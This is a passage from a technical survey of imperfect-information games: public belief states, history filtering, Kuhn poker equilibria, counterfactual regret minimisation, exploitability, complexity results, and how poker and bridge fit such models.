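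*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) used this idea in a single program that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. In chess and Go, each public state has only one possible situation, so the public belief state is just the position on the board.

The public belief state includes hands that a player knows she does not have, because her opponent still has to consider them. In *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games*, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024) use Liar's Dice to explain what goes wrong when these hands are left out. Two players each roll a two-sided die in secret, and the first player rolls a 1. The program playing for her samples only situations in which she has a 1, then analyses each as though both dice were visible. In every sample, the opponent knows that the claim "I have a two" is false, so the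 program never bluffs, and an opponent who notices this can trust every claim it makes.

Sampling from the public distribution instead includes the situations in which she has a 2, so bluffing can work, but it ignores her actual roll. Arjonilla and colleagues therefore mix the two distributions. With equal weights, the two situations that fit her roll have probability 37.5% each and the other two have 12.5% each. The mixture improved the play of two standard search methods, and the best weights varied with the stage of the game.

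A correct public belief can still lead to a bad strategy. In the small game above, always folding the queen is one of B's best replies. But if B does this regularly, A can bet with every jack and lose an average of half a unit with that card instead of a full unit. The small game does not show this danger because A's earlier choices are fixed.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the problem with a version of Matching Pennies. B lays his penny first and covers it. A wins 1 from him for two heads, 2 for two tails and nothing if the faces differ. In equilibrium, both show heads two thirds of the time. If A believes that B's penny shows heads with probability ⅔, either move wins her ⅔ on average, so always playing heads seems as good as any other strategy. But B can respond by always playing tails, and A then wins nothing.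 Programs that start from the middle of a game can guard against this by giving the opponent an imaginary option to take a fixed payoff instead of continuing.

### Two hands from one deck

*Student of Games* defines the public belief state with a separate distribution for each player. This is harmless when each player rolls his own dice, but cards from a shared deck need more care because two players cannot hold the same card. After A's bet in Kuhn poker, an onlooker believes she holds the jack with probability ¼ and the king with probability ¾. Because A probably has the king, the onlooker also thinks B is less likely to have it, and puts his chances of holding the jack, queen and king at ⅜, ½ and ⅛.

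Multiplying the two distributions gives a probability of 3/32 that both players have the jack, and the same for the king. Impossible deals therefore receive 3/16 of the total probability. Deleting them and rescaling the rest still gives wrong probabilities. For example, the deal in which A has the jack and B has the king gets probability 1/26 instead of 1/8.

Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023), in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, calculate the probability of a history as the product of separate contributions from chance and from each player:

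- Chance contributes ⅙ for each pair of different cards, and 0 for a pair of equal cards.
- A contributes the probability that she would bet with her card: ¼ for the jack, 0 for the queen and ¾ for the king.
- B contributes 1 for every card, because he has not moved yet.

The products are 1/24 for each deal in which A has the jack and ⅛ for each deal in which she has the king. Dividing each product by the sum of all four, ⅓, gives the probabilities in the earlier table. Two separate lists are therefore enough, as long as each records only what one player's choices contribute and the modeller also keeps the probabilities of the deal.

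The alternative is to store one joint distribution over both hands, as in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026). *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) also uses one, and shows how to obtain a single player's belief from it. The belief consists of the entries that fit the player's own cards, rescaled to sum to 1. If B has the queen, the remaining entries are ⅛ and ⅜, which become ¼ and ¾, as before.

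### A coordinator who sees no cards

Public beliefs can also help partners choose their moves. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) developed the *common-information method* for teams whose members share a goal but see different things. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the partners share. She doesn't know a partner's private position, so she gives him a *prescription*, a rule that lists a move for every position he may be in, and he plays the move listed for his own.

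The coordinator chose the rules, so she knows how likely each public move was with each hand. She can use this to update the public belief by Bayes' rule, then choose the next set of rules. This turns the team's problem into a single-agent decision problem, for which standard methods exist.

In the example of Nayyar and colleagues, two partners see the same public signal, each also sees a private one, and each then chooses between two actions. Every signal is either 0 or 1. A complete strategy for one partner must give an action for each of the four combinations of public and private signals, so each partner has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs. Once the coordinator has seen the public signal, a rule only has to give an action for each value of the private signal, so each partner has 2² = 4 rules, which makes 16 pairs. Solving separately for each value of the public signal means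 comparing 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the coordinator chooses among 16 pairs of rules. A victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers has a private clue that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both go through the correct door and −10 if both go through the wrong one. If the penalty for splitting up is 2, both should follow their clues, for an average score of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the clues averages −0.4, so the rescuers should ignore them and both always choose the same door, which averages 0. A rescuer who considered only his own clue could not work this out.

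The number of rules grows quickly. In Kuhn poker, a rule assigns one of two moves to each of three cards, so there are 2³ = 8 rules at each public state. For A's first lead in the trick game, ten hands with two choices each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three partners with eight possible observations and four moves each have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of rules for a single step.

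Opponents can each have a coordinator, but they can't share one. Garrido-Merchán describes the result, for two-player zero-sum games, as a game of perfect information between two coordinators when the players' strategies are common knowledge. This is a much stronger assumption for opponents than for partners. A partner wants to follow the coordinator's rule, but an opponent may secretly follow a different one, which makes the public belief wrong.

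Vasal and colleagues therefore warn that the team method does not carry over directly to equilibria. Their method first works backwards, finding rules that are best replies to each other for every possible public belief. It then works forwards from the start of the game, using Bayes' rule to find the beliefs that actually arise. Ouyang and colleagues also work backwards over public beliefs. Both methods allow signalling but assume that the players' private information is independent at the start, so neither covers hands dealt from a shared deck unless the modeller extends it.

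Sang and Maheshwari assume instead that the public belief after any given sequence of public events is the same whatever strategies the players use. Kuhn poker does not satisfy this assumption, because the probability that A has the jack after she bets may be ¼ or 0, depending on her strategy. They also describe two obstacles in games that go on indefinitely: there are infinitely many possible public beliefs, and the rules become longer as private information accumulates. To address these, they let players use only a fixed number of recent observations. If the influence of older information fades quickly enough, an equilibrium of the shortened game is close to an equilibrium of the original. The influence of a card that a player keeps until the showdown does not fade in this way.

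For contests between two teams, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, build a "belief game" in which each team acts as a single player with perfect recall. Standard methods can solve it, but it may be exponentially larger than the original. Carminati and colleagues reduce the size by storing repeated situations only once. The size of their representation is then at most proportional to

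|H| (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1),

where |H| is the number of nodes in the original tree, *b* is the largest number of moves at any node and *k* measures how much the partners' information differs. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when *k* was small. Partners with large private hands remain difficult.

### The cost of finding consistent hands

All these methods need the hidden hands that fit the public record, or at least a representative sample. Solinas and colleagues call this task *history filtering* and show that even finding one consistent history can be intractable. In their example, one player secretly marks each of *m* statements true or false. The game then repeatedly reveals a random condition that the marks satisfy, such as "statement 1 is true, or statement 4 is false, or statement 7 is true". Finding marks that satisfy all the revealed conditions is the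 satisfiability problem, which has no efficient general solution unless P = NP.

Solinas and colleagues prove that the histories behind each public state can be listed efficiently if and only if their number grows at most polynomially with the length of the game. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, which allows at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands. If the number of private cards grows with the length of the game, the number of deals grows exponentially. In Oh Hell, a trick-taking game, a public state with a full deck can have more than 10⁶¹ histories.

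Finding one possible deal is nevertheless easy in trick-taking games. Players usually have to follow suit if they can, so a player who doesn't has none of that suit left. Suppose two players hold three cards each, and the six cards are three hearts, two spades and one club. Without further information, there are 20 ways to divide them. If the first player has no spades and the second has no clubs, the first must have the club and the second must have both spades. The second player's remaining card is one of the three hearts, which leaves only three possible deals. For larger hands, Solinas and colleagues use a standard network-flow algorithm to assign suits to players.

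Solinas and colleagues' sampler starts from one valid deal and moves to others by exchanging cards between players. It accepts or rejects each exchange by comparing how well the deals before and after it fit the players' strategies. They prove that every deal eventually appears in proportion to its probability, but not how quickly this happens in general. In one test on Oh Hell, 400 samples, which took 8,000 steps, gave a good estimate of a public belief state's value. A full calculation would have covered 544,320 histories.

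The simplest alternative is to sample the possible states with equal probability, but this assumes, as *Inner-Learning* does, that the opponent's moves don't indicate which states are more likely. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that such samples are often far from the true state, which makes a program's evaluations unreliable.

In some games, a program can list every position one player considers possible but not every position relevant to common knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, study Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. A player often has a million possible positions to consider, and can have a billion. But the opponent may consider positions that the player has ruled out, and from each of those the player might consider others. Nine levels of this "I think that you think" reasoning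 can connect two positions that look unrelated, and following the chain to the end can produce 10¹⁸ positions.

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, keeps the player's own possibility set and samples at most a few hundred positions from it for each move. It discards a position if the player knows that the opponent knows that the player has ruled it out. This can remove relevant positions, so it does not guarantee an optimal strategy. Obscuro still scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and surpassed the best human players.

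Kubicek and colleagues train a neural network, of the type used for language models, to generate sequences of moves and chance events that could have led to the current situation, instead of listing the positions. Using these samples, their program won more than 80% of its Battleship games against an opponent that did no such additional calculation during play. The program revises its strategy at each decision, so the network has to keep learning during the game. Otherwise it would keep generating positions that were likely under the old strategy, and the program would prepare for the wrong ones.

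## Finding good strategies when positions are hidden

Once a player knows how likely each opposing hand is, they can choose a move by solving every possible deal as if all the cards were face up and averaging the results. Several successful programs work this way, but the method fails even in a game as simple as Kuhn poker.

### Solving each deal face up

If both cards in Kuhn poker are visible, the player with the higher card wins one unit, because the other player will not call a bet he is sure to lose and gains nothing by betting himself. Player A has the higher card in three of the six deals, so the face-up games are worth 0 to her on average. When the cards are hidden, the game is worth −1/18 to her.

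Averaging also leads to bad moves. Suppose a program treats the opponent's two possible cards as equally likely and bets whenever betting and passing look equally good. It never bluffs with the jack, because in every deal it imagines, the opponent can see the jack and calls. It calls every bet with the queen, because it expects to win two units from the jack and lose two to the king, which averages 0, while folding loses 1. Two copies of this program break even against each other, but an opponent who never bluffs, always bets the king and folds the queen to any bet beats the program by an average of 1/6 of a unit per hand in either seat.

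The program wrongly makes a separate plan for each deal. Suppose A holds the queen and considers passing. In the face-up analysis, she would call a later bet from the jack and fold to one from the king, so passing is worth 1 against the jack and −1 against the king, or 0 on average. In the real game she cannot tell these positions apart, so she must call with the same probability in both. Passing with the queen is then worth −1/3 against good play.

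*MAPLE* calls this error *strategy fusion* and distinguishes it from a failure to consider what the opponent knows. That failure causes the missing bluffs, as it did in Liar's Dice. *MAPLE*'s own search method keeps one tree for all the sampled positions, so it must choose one move for all of them. This reduces strategy fusion, but the program still evaluates each sampled position as though it were fully visible.

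### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

To solve the real game, we can begin by removing choices that never help. Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king to a bet. Kuhn also rules out opening with a bet when A holds the queen, because passing and calling later does at least as well. For B, betting the queen after a pass is pointless, because only the king will call. A's 27 plans and B's 64 then shrink to 8 and 4, and only five probabilities remain:

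| Probability | Player and card | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| α | A, jack | Open with a bet (a bluff) |
| β | A, queen | Call after passing and facing a bet |
| γ | A, king | Open with a bet |
| ξ | B, jack | Bet after a pass (a bluff) |
| η | B, queen | Call a bet |

A player randomises in equilibrium only if the choices are equally good, so each player's probabilities have to make the *other* player indifferent.

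Take A's jack. If she passes, she loses 1 whatever happens. If she bets, the king calls and she loses 2, while the queen calls with probability η. Her average gain from betting is therefore

½(−2) + ½[(1 − η) − 2η] = −½ − 3η/2,

which equals −1 if η = ⅓. If B called less often, she would bluff with every jack, and he would then do better by calling.

If A holds the queen and passes, and B then bets, B has either the king or the jack as a bluff, in the ratio 1 to ξ. A loses 1 by folding. Calling gives her (2ξ − 2)/(1 + ξ) on average, which also equals −1 if ξ = ⅓.

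When B holds the queen and A bets, the odds that A has the jack rather than the king are α to γ. As we saw in the previous section, B loses 1 on average whether he calls or folds if the jack has probability ¼, which means α = γ/3.

The last condition comes from B's choice between bluffing and passing when he holds the jack. After A passes, A has the queen or the king in the ratio 1 to 1 − γ. With these weights, bluffing gains B 1 − 3β against the queen and loses him 2(1 − γ) against the king, while passing loses him 1 + (1 − γ) in total. Bluffing and passing have equal payoffs when β = (γ + 1)/3.

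The equilibria are therefore

α = γ/3, β = (γ + 1)/3, ξ = η = ⅓,

with any γ from 0 to 1. Kuhn showed that there are no others. The betting frequencies in the previous section belong to the equilibrium with γ = ¾, in which A bluffs with a quarter of her jacks and calls with 7/12 of her queens. A can choose γ freely because her king earns 7/6 on average whether she bets and hopes for a call from the queen, or passes and hopes for a bluff from the jack.

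At γ = 0, A never opens with a bet, so B cannot use Bayes' rule to form a belief about her card if she does. He must still plan to call a third of the time when he holds the queen. A would gain by betting her king if he called more often, and by betting her jack if he called less often.

A's average gains with the jack, queen and king are −1, −⅓ and 7/6. The average of these three is −1/18, the value of the game. We can check this by adding up the six deals for arbitrary probabilities, which gives A an average gain of

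⅙ [α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) + γ(η − ξ) − ξ].

At ξ = η = ⅓ the first three terms are zero, so A loses 1/18 however she sets her probabilities. If she does not randomise, the best she can guarantee is a loss of 1/6. Kuhn attributes her disadvantage to having to act first.

The solution changes abruptly with the size of the bet. If the bet is smaller than the ante, A should always bet the king. If it is between one and two antes, she should never bluff and always pass the king. She has a choice of equilibria only when the bet equals the ante.

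### A linear program over sequences

Indifference conditions are convenient in a game with five unknown probabilities, but a larger game needs a systematic method. One option is to write the game as a matrix of complete plans and use linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. However, the matrix can become too large. Ganzfried (2025) explains in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* that the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, while the number of *sequences* grows only linearly. A sequence consists of a player's actions on the way to some point in the tree, together with the information he had when he took each one.

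In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two moves each, which gives 12 sequences, plus the empty sequence from before the player's first move. The *sequence form* assigns a weight to each sequence, equal to the product of the player's own probabilities along it. With γ = ¾, A's weights for the queen are as follows:

| A's sequence with the queen | Weight |
|---|---|
| bet | 0 |
| pass | 1 |
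| pass, then call | 7/12 |
| pass, then fold | 5/12 |

The last two weights add up to the weight of "pass", because A must do one or the other if B bets. The probability of the last move in a sequence is the weight of that sequence divided by the weight of the sequence it extends. Using the weights as unknowns makes the gain linear in each player's weights. If the probabilities were the unknowns, the gain would contain products of the probabilities of A's first and second choices.

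If *x* and *y* are the lists of A's and B's weights, A's problem is to

maximise over *x* the minimum over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Uy*,

subject to *Ex* = *e*, *Fy* = *f*, *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0.

Each entry of *U* is the sum of A's gains at all endings reached by one pair of sequences, with each gain multiplied by the probabilities of the chance moves leading to it. For example, when A bets with the jack and B calls with the queen, the entry is ⅙ × (−2) = −⅓. Under the equations *Ex* = *e* and *Fy* = *f*, the empty sequence has weight 1, and the weight of the sequence leading to each information set equals the total weight of its one-move extensions there.

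We still have to remove the minimum over B's replies. In Kuhn poker B acts only once per hand, so we can introduce a number *v* for each of his six information sets, and require it to be no larger than A's contribution from either reply. When B holds the queen and faces a bet, let *x*_J and *x*_K be A's weights for betting the jack and the king. The constraints are

*v* ≤ (*x*_J + *x*_K)/6 if B folds,

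*v* ≤ (2*x*_K − 2*x*_J)/6 if B calls.

The program maximises the sum of the six values of *v*, so at the optimum each equals the smaller of its two limits, which corresponds to B's better reply. The limits here are equal when *x*_K = 3*x*_J, as in the indifference condition. The maximum sum is −1/18. If a player can act more than once, the constraints also link each of his information sets to the later ones.

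Removing bad moves before solving the program makes it smaller. Ganzfried gives a polynomial-time test for whether a move is *dominated*, meaning that some mixture of the other moves at the same information set does at least as well against everything the opponent might do, and sometimes better. The test works in two-player games with perfect recall if the player making the move has no later decision. It would remove B's call with the jack, which always loses 2, while folding loses 1.

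### Learning from regret

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) improves a strategy by repeated play against itself. A player's *regret* for a move is how much better he would have done by always choosing it than by playing as he did. The regret is "counterfactual" because each move's gain is calculated as if the player had tried to reach the information set. The calculation therefore includes the probabilities of the deal and of the opponent's moves, but not those of the player's own earlier moves.

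Schmid describes a procedure that amounts to the following:

1. Set all regrets to zero and give each move at an information set the same probability.
2. Go through the tree and calculate the counterfactual value of each move at each information set.
3. Subtract the value of the player's current mixture from the value of each move, and add the difference to that move's regret.
4. Choose new probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets. If no regret is positive, make all moves equally likely again.
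5. Add the strategy to a running average, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching each information set, and return to step 2.

Suppose B holds the queen and A bets, on the first pass through Kuhn poker. Each deal has probability ⅙ and A bets half the time with every card, so the jack and the king each have weight 1/12:

| B's move | Against the jack | Against the king | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
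| Call | 2/12 | −2/12 | 0 |
| Fold | −1/12 | −1/12 | −1/6 |

B currently calls half the time, so his mixture is worth −1/12. His regret for calling becomes 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12, and his regret for folding becomes −1/6 + 1/12 = −1/12. Only calling has positive regret, so on the next pass he always calls.

A updates her strategy on the same pass and decides to bet with every card. Both players' strategies are poor. A will lose too much when B calls her bluffs, so she will bluff less, and folding the queen will become attractive to B again. The current strategies may keep shifting in response to each other, but their averages approach an equilibrium.

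This works because a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at his information sets, so he can reduce each one separately. In a two-player zero-sum game, if *R*_A and *R*_B are the players' total regrets after *T* passes, neither can gain more than

(*R*_A + *R*_B)/*T*

by abandoning the average strategies. With the rule in step 4, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

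A variant called CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later strategies more weight in the average. In the example, it would erase B's regret of −1/12 for folding, so he could return to folding sooner. CFR+ was fast enough to solve limit Texas hold'em. According to Schmid, nobody really knows why it often converges so much faster than guaranteed. Other variants sample part of the tree on each pass, which takes much less computation per pass but adds noise to the regrets.

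### Searching with a learned value function

If a tree is too large for repeated passes, a program can search only the next few moves and estimate the rest. A chess program estimates one number for each position where the search stops. With hidden cards, the estimate has to depend on the public belief state and include a value for each hand, because CFR uses those values to calculate regrets.

The search runs CFR on the next few moves. On each pass, it sends the probabilities of the players' hands down the tree. Where the search stops, a neural network takes the public state and these probabilities and returns a value for every hand of each player. The search sends these values back up the tree, updates the regrets and changes the strategies. The new strategies change the hand probabilities where the search stops, so the network must estimate the values again on the next pass. Solving many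 smaller games that start at different public belief states can provide training examples for the network.

After making a move, the program can discard its solution and search again at its next decision. It has to store the probability of each of its own hands under the strategy it has followed, and how much the opponent could have gained with each of his hands. Without the opponent's figures, the new solution might do well against the hands he is expected to hold but give him a reason to play differently earlier in the game, as in the example of A's extra bluffs in the previous section.

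The values of individual hands can be hard to learn because they can jump when a player's beliefs change slightly. Suppose A has bet in Kuhn poker. In equilibrium, she bets with one jack for every three kings. If B expects slightly fewer jacks than this, he folds every queen, and A's jack is worth −½. If he expects slightly more, he calls with every queen, and her jack is worth −2. At exactly one to three, he is indifferent between folding and calling with a queen, so her jack can have any value in between. The average over all hands does not jump, because the gains and losses cancel out across hands.

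Schmid shows that if the hand probabilities change a little, the old strategies remain nearly optimal and the values they produce change only a little. A network can therefore learn values for nearly optimal play without reproducing every jump.

### Measuring a strategy by its worst opponent

A match between two programs may not reveal their faults, as the two face-up players showed by breaking even. *Exploitability* measures how much a strategy would lose to an opponent who knew it and replied perfectly. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of strategies (π_A, π_B) in a two-player zero-sum game as

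½ [max *J*(π′_A, π_B) − min *J*(π_A, π′_B)],

where *J* is A's average gain. The maximum is over all of A's strategies π′_A and the minimum over all of B's strategies π′_B. The result is what the perfect opponent wins on average if he plays half the games in each seat. It is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

For the face-up program, the maximum is 1/6 and the minimum is −1/6, so its exploitability is

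½ [1/6 − (−1/6)] = 1/6.

For any of Kuhn's equilibria, both terms are −1/18, so the exploitability is zero. The value of the game cancels out, so A's disadvantage doesn't increase the exploitability.

Calculating exploitability requires finding the best reply over the whole game, which is often impractical. Many researchers therefore use very small games or matches between programs. Matches can be misleading because one program may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

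### What self-play learns

In *self-play*, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. In the simplest version, each player in turn adopts the best reply to the other's current strategy. Schmid gives a small game in which this fails. Two players each show a coin. A wins 1 for two heads and 4 for two tails, and loses 2 if the faces differ. In equilibrium both players show heads two thirds of the time, but over the sequence of best replies each shows heads only half the time. Even the average strategy is therefore not an equilibrium, and if A played it, A would lose half a unit per round to an opponent who always showed heads.

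The underlying problem, Garrido-Merchán explains, is that methods designed for one learner treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. That assumption is correct only when the opponents have stopped learning.

Fictitious play, in which each player replies to the *average* of the opponent's past strategies, solves the problem in two-player zero-sum games, though the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially. Another method, double oracle, solves a small matrix of strategies, expands the matrix with the best replies to that solution, and repeats. For about a decade, researchers combined these methods and CFR with neural networks because they expected ordinary self-play to fail.

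Rudolph and colleagues tested this expectation on *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a neural network to make profitable moves more likely. They used Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Each game has 6 to 27 million information sets, but their code could calculate exploitability exactly in about 30 to 90 seconds. They compared three standard policy gradient methods with four specialised ones in 7,000 training runs. For every method and game, they tried 50 settings, then trained the best five again from ten new random starts.

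The specialised methods never outperformed the standard ones, and most were much worse. Rudolph and colleagues think earlier studies may have tuned the standard methods badly, in particular by rewarding randomness too little. Their successful methods reward random play and limit how far the strategy can change in one update. Both features make it harder for the players to get stuck in a cycle of reacting to each other's changes.

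The result doesn't show that CFR is obsolete. The comparison included only one neural version of it, and the researchers used a table-based form of CFR to compute near-equilibrium reference strategies. Four of the five games were also similar to each other, and every run stopped after ten million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods were still improving at that point.

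Standard policy gradient methods also have a weakness specific to games with random equilibria. They judge a move by what happened afterwards, which depends partly on later random choices. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with Matching Pennies. If B mixes evenly, A's choice of heads is worth 0 on average, but each game gives +1 or −1. The usual estimator, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), passes this noise on to the learner even when given the exact value of every position. The noise persists because the players have to keep randomising, whereas it would fade as they improved in a game where the best play is deterministic.

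Fan and Farina therefore train a second network to estimate the value of each possible move. During training, this network receives both players' private information, although the players cannot see each other's. Their method averages over the moves a player might make next instead of relying on the one the player happened to make. This reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with well-tuned standard methods in medium-sized games. The improvement depends on accurate estimates, since an inaccurate second network replaces the sampling noise with its own errors.

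### How hard the problem is

For a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree. The sequence-form program gives the same guarantee. Both guarantees depend on all three conditions. No efficient general method is known for finding an equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players.

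Without perfect recall, Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player can guarantee a given average gain. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, show that even a game with one player and no chance moves can be this hard. They also give a small example of what forgetting does. A player chooses left or right three times, without remembering earlier choices or even how many he has made. He loses 2 for three lefts, 1 for three rights and nothing otherwise. If he chooses left with probability *p*, his average gain is

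−2*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³,

which is highest at *p* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. No fraction expresses this number exactly. With a memory, he could simply go left once and then right, and lose nothing.

A natural way to model a partnership is as a single player who forgets. In bridge, this player forgets one partner's hand whenever the other has to act. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) studies games with forgetful players for this reason.

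Ruling out randomisation can also make the best plan harder to compute. For players with perfect recall, Hansen and colleagues find the non-random plan with the best guaranteed payoff in linear time if there are no chance moves, but the problem is NP-hard if there are chance moves, such as dealing cards.

Reif showed that some two-player games require doubly exponential time, but he measures time against the size of a compact description of the game, not the size of its tree. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) treats these as two separate settings, because the rules of a game can be far shorter than its tree. For example, the rules of a game with *n* hidden switches may take only about *n* lines, but the switches have 2ⁿ positions, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) sets of positions that a player might have to consider. Five switches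 give 32 positions and more than four billion sets, and each additional switch squares the number of sets. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the tree can therefore be impractically slow even when the rules are short.

Reif also differs in asking whether a player can force a win without randomising, while Koller and Megiddo's algorithm maximises an average gain and allows random choices.

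With three players, two of them on the same team, the problem can be undecidable. Reif and Peterson cite their earlier proof that this can happen even if the game uses only constant space, and Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, show that such a game can simulate any computation. The number of positions is finite, but play may have no fixed limit, and a strategy can depend on everything a player has seen. A single player can summarise that history as a set of possible positions. Partners who see different things must also consider what the other thinks is possible, and what the other thinks they think, so perhaps no finite summary is enough.

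*Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication* (2022) proves that some of these team games remain undecidable when partners communicate less often than they move. Restricting what each player knows can change this. *Games with a Weak Adversary* (2014) shows that deciding three-player games in which the first player knows less than the second takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

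The results differ in what they take as input and what they ask:

| Game | Input | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, perfect recall | Complete tree | Which strategies form an equilibrium? | Polynomial time |
| Two players, zero-sum, no perfect recall | Complete tree | Can a player guarantee a given average gain? | NP-hard |
| Two players, hidden positions | Compact rules | Can a player force a win without randomising? | Doubly exponential time in the worst case |
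| Three players, two of them partners with different information | Compact rules | Can the partners force a win without randomising? | Undecidable in general |

An undecidable game has no finite tree to use as input, so it cannot appear in the first two rows. Bridge has a finite tree, but it is far too large to write down. The polynomial algorithm for two players with perfect recall also does not apply to bridge, because partners hold different hands.

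## Card and board games written with hidden positions

Pavlovic's arena best suits games in which each player sees his own hand and changes no other. Several well-known games break one of these conditions. A capture in fog-of-war chess removes an opponent's piece, and Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own.

| Game | Private position | Public part | What changes the private position | Do payoffs depend on hidden positions? |
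|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em | Two cards | Shared cards, betting, chips | Nothing | Yes, if nobody folds |
| Bridge | A hand of up to 13 cards | Bids, cards played, one exposed hand | Playing a card | No, only on the contract and the tricks won |
| Battleship | A fleet | Shots and their results | Nothing | Only through the answers "hit" and "miss" |
| Mastermind | A code | Guesses and answers | Nothing | Only through the answers |
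| Stratego | The types of a player's pieces | The squares they occupy, revealed types | Moves and battles | Yes, until a battle reveals the pieces |
| Fog-of-war chess | A player's own pieces and what they can see | The rules and starting position | Both players' moves | Yes, because a move wins if the hidden king is on the target square |
| Hanabi | The other players' cards | Hints, discards, cards played | Other players' moves and draws | Yes, because a card scores only if it fits |
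| Pokémon doubles | Reserves and exact statistics | Both teams, the creatures in play | Choosing the team, bringing in reserves | Yes, through the damage attacks do |

Published figures for the sizes of these games are hard to compare because they may be counts of deals, one player's private positions, the positions a player considers possible, or all nodes of the game tree, and a game can be very large by one measure and small by another.

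### Texas hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three stages, with betting before the first stage and after each one. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins, chosen from a player's own two cards and the shared ones. A player's private position stays the same throughout, but its value changes with every shared card. In the model of Schmid and colleagues, the public state includes the shared cards, the betting and the players' chips.

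There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. A player who has seen his own cards has to consider 1,225 hands for the opponent, and seeing all five shared cards reduces this only to 990. He has to interpret the betting to learn more about the opponent's hand.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the game tree of two-player no-limit hold'em at more than 10¹⁶⁴ nodes. The cards account for only a small part of this, since both hands and the three stages of shared cards can be dealt in about 5.6 × 10¹³ ways. The rest comes from the betting, because players in computer matches usually start with 20,000 chips each and can bet almost any number of them. The tree of limit hold'em is far smaller.

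Programs have been able to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em since the late 2010s. One of the strongest current programs is GTO Wizard AI, a commercial product. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company that makes the program, reports a 2022 match against Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition. GTO Wizard AI won by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets, and a strong professional typically wins about five per hundred hands.

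Slumbot is still a difficult opponent for new methods. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes a program that learns its own bet sizes instead of choosing from a fixed list. After four days of training, it played 900,000 hands against Slumbot and won 1.35 ± 3.67 big blinds per hundred hands, which is too close to zero to show that the program is better.

Provost and colleagues also had 14 language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. All of them lost. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 ± 3 big blinds per hundred hands, compared with 136 for the much older GPT-4. It misread its own private cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. The models also seemed to consider only the hand they held and not the others they might have held in the same situation. Before the shared cards appeared,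 GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could tell what it had.

*PokerSkill* analyses the current situation and gives a language model only the expert advice that applies to it. With this help, GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 ± 2.1 big blinds per hundred hands, well below Slumbot's. But GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not take full advantage of predictable players. An opponent that adapted might win more.

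*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks 28 language models at two-player no-limit hold'em. GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412. The 95% intervals of the first two overlap. The ratings compare language models with each other, so they do not measure how close GPT-6 Astra is to GTO Wizard AI.

### Bridge and other partnership games

Bridge has four players, each with 13 cards, in two partnerships. The players first bid for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of the 13 tricks. The declarer, one member of the partnership that wins the bidding, then plays both of its hands. After the first lead, the declarer's partner lays his cards face up, so his private position becomes public. The hidden hands shrink by one card per trick, as in the small trick game.

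The winner of a trick depends only on the four cards played, the suit led and the trump suit, all of which are public. The score jumps when the declarer reaches the promised number of tricks, so a matrix that awards a fixed gain for each trick does not work. The modeller should instead count the tricks publicly and calculate the payoff at the end.

Partners receive the same payoff but see different cards. They can exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play, and the rules require them to tell the opponents what their bids mean. This makes part of each partnership's strategy public, although a player may depart from an agreement if doing so surprises his partner as much as the opponents.

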